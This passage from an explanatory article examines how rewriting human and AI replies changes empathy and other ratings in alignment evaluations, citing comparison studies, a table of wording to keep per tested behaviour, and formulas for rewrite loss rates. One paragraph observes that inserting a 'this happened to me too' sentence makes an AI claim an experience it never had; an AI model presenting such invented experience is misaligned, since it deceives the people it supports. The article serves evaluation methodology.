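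The text made a difference of about one point, and the label about 0.3. The label had a larger effect in Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, where GPT-4's lead over trained crisis responders fell from 0.83 points to 0.38 when readers saw who had written each reply.

Ruben and colleagues also had assistants code the replies without knowing who wrote them. The chatbot's replies contained more reassurance, validation of feelings and collaborative language, while the physicians' seemed more rushed. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted supportive wording into ten tactics and found that AI models mostly follow one template, in which they paraphrase and validate what the person wrote before giving advice and information.

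In the first study, the models never used the tactic of sharing a similar experience. The hired writers used it in 17.2% of their replies, and Reddit users in the second study used it in 68.2% of theirs. A sentence such as "I've had that happen to me too" can comfort someone, and it also strongly suggests that a person wrote the reply. A rewriter that deletes the sentence to hide the source removes some of the support, and one that adds it to an AI's reply makes the AI claim an experience it never had.

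Revision can greatly change ratings. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals gave at least 4 points for empathy to about 43% of explanations by physicians alone, 42% of those by AI alone, and 85% of AI drafts that physicians had revised. If a rewriter had a similar effect on physicians' replies, the evaluator would mostly be measuring the warmth the rewriter added. If the rewriter removed reassurance from both the physicians' and the AI's replies, the ratings would no longer measure empathy.

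But more than wording matters to the person receiving support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that the AI's lead over human partners came mainly from participants who had wanted to talk to an AI. A model judge rated the AI's messages equally empathic whether or not the participant had chosen an AI.

None of these comparisons had judges score the same human replies before and after restyling. Restyling might reverse the AI's lead in empathy or moral judgment, but these studies don't show that it does.

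### Deciding what a rewriter may change

The evidence suggests a procedure for alignment evaluations, although none of these studies proposes all of it. The evaluator names the behavior, lists the wording that expresses it, and checks on labelled examples that the rewriter preserves it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant come close to the first step when they suggest asking judges whether an answer contains a specific kind of harm, instead of which answer is safer.

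The same words can be essential in one test and removable in another:

| Behavior being tested | Wording to keep | Wording the rewriter may change |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | "Probably", "I don't know", percentages | Greetings, exclamation marks, apologies |
| Withholding dangerous material | The refusal, and anything supplied after it | Apologies, closing offers of help |
| Flattery | Compliments, agreement with the user's claims | Headings, bold type, spelling |
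| Warmth | Reassurance, apologies, shared experiences | Fonts, bullet points, spelling |

For the check, some people label a set of human and AI texts for the behavior, and others label the rewrites without seeing the originals. The set should include texts whose wording could suggest the wrong label, such as an apology followed by dangerous instructions or a refusal without an apology.

Let $p$ be the share of texts that show the behavior, $d$ the share of those that lose it in the rewrite, and $c$ the share of the other texts that gain it. After the rewrite, the share that shows the behavior is

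$$p(1 - d) + (1 - p)c$$

If $d$ and $c$ are the same for human and AI texts, the rewrite multiplies the gap between the two groups by $1 - d - c$. With $d = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. In the car noise example, where the behavior is hedging, the direct style has $d = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the cautious style has $d = 0$ and $c = 1$, so either style removes the gap.

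Unequal losses can reverse the gap, just as unequal effects on scores can. Suppose that 60% of the human answers and 50% of the AI answers express appropriate doubt. The rewriter misses informal hedges like "I reckon", so it deletes the doubt from 30% of these human answers but only 5% of these AI answers. The shares fall to 42% and 47.5%, which makes the AI look more careful than the people. The evaluator therefore has to calculate $d$ and $c$ separately for each source.

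A small check can miss such losses. If the behavior survives in all 50 test examples from one source, the rewriter could still be deleting it from up to about 6% of that source's texts. With 300 examples and no losses, that figure falls to about 1%.
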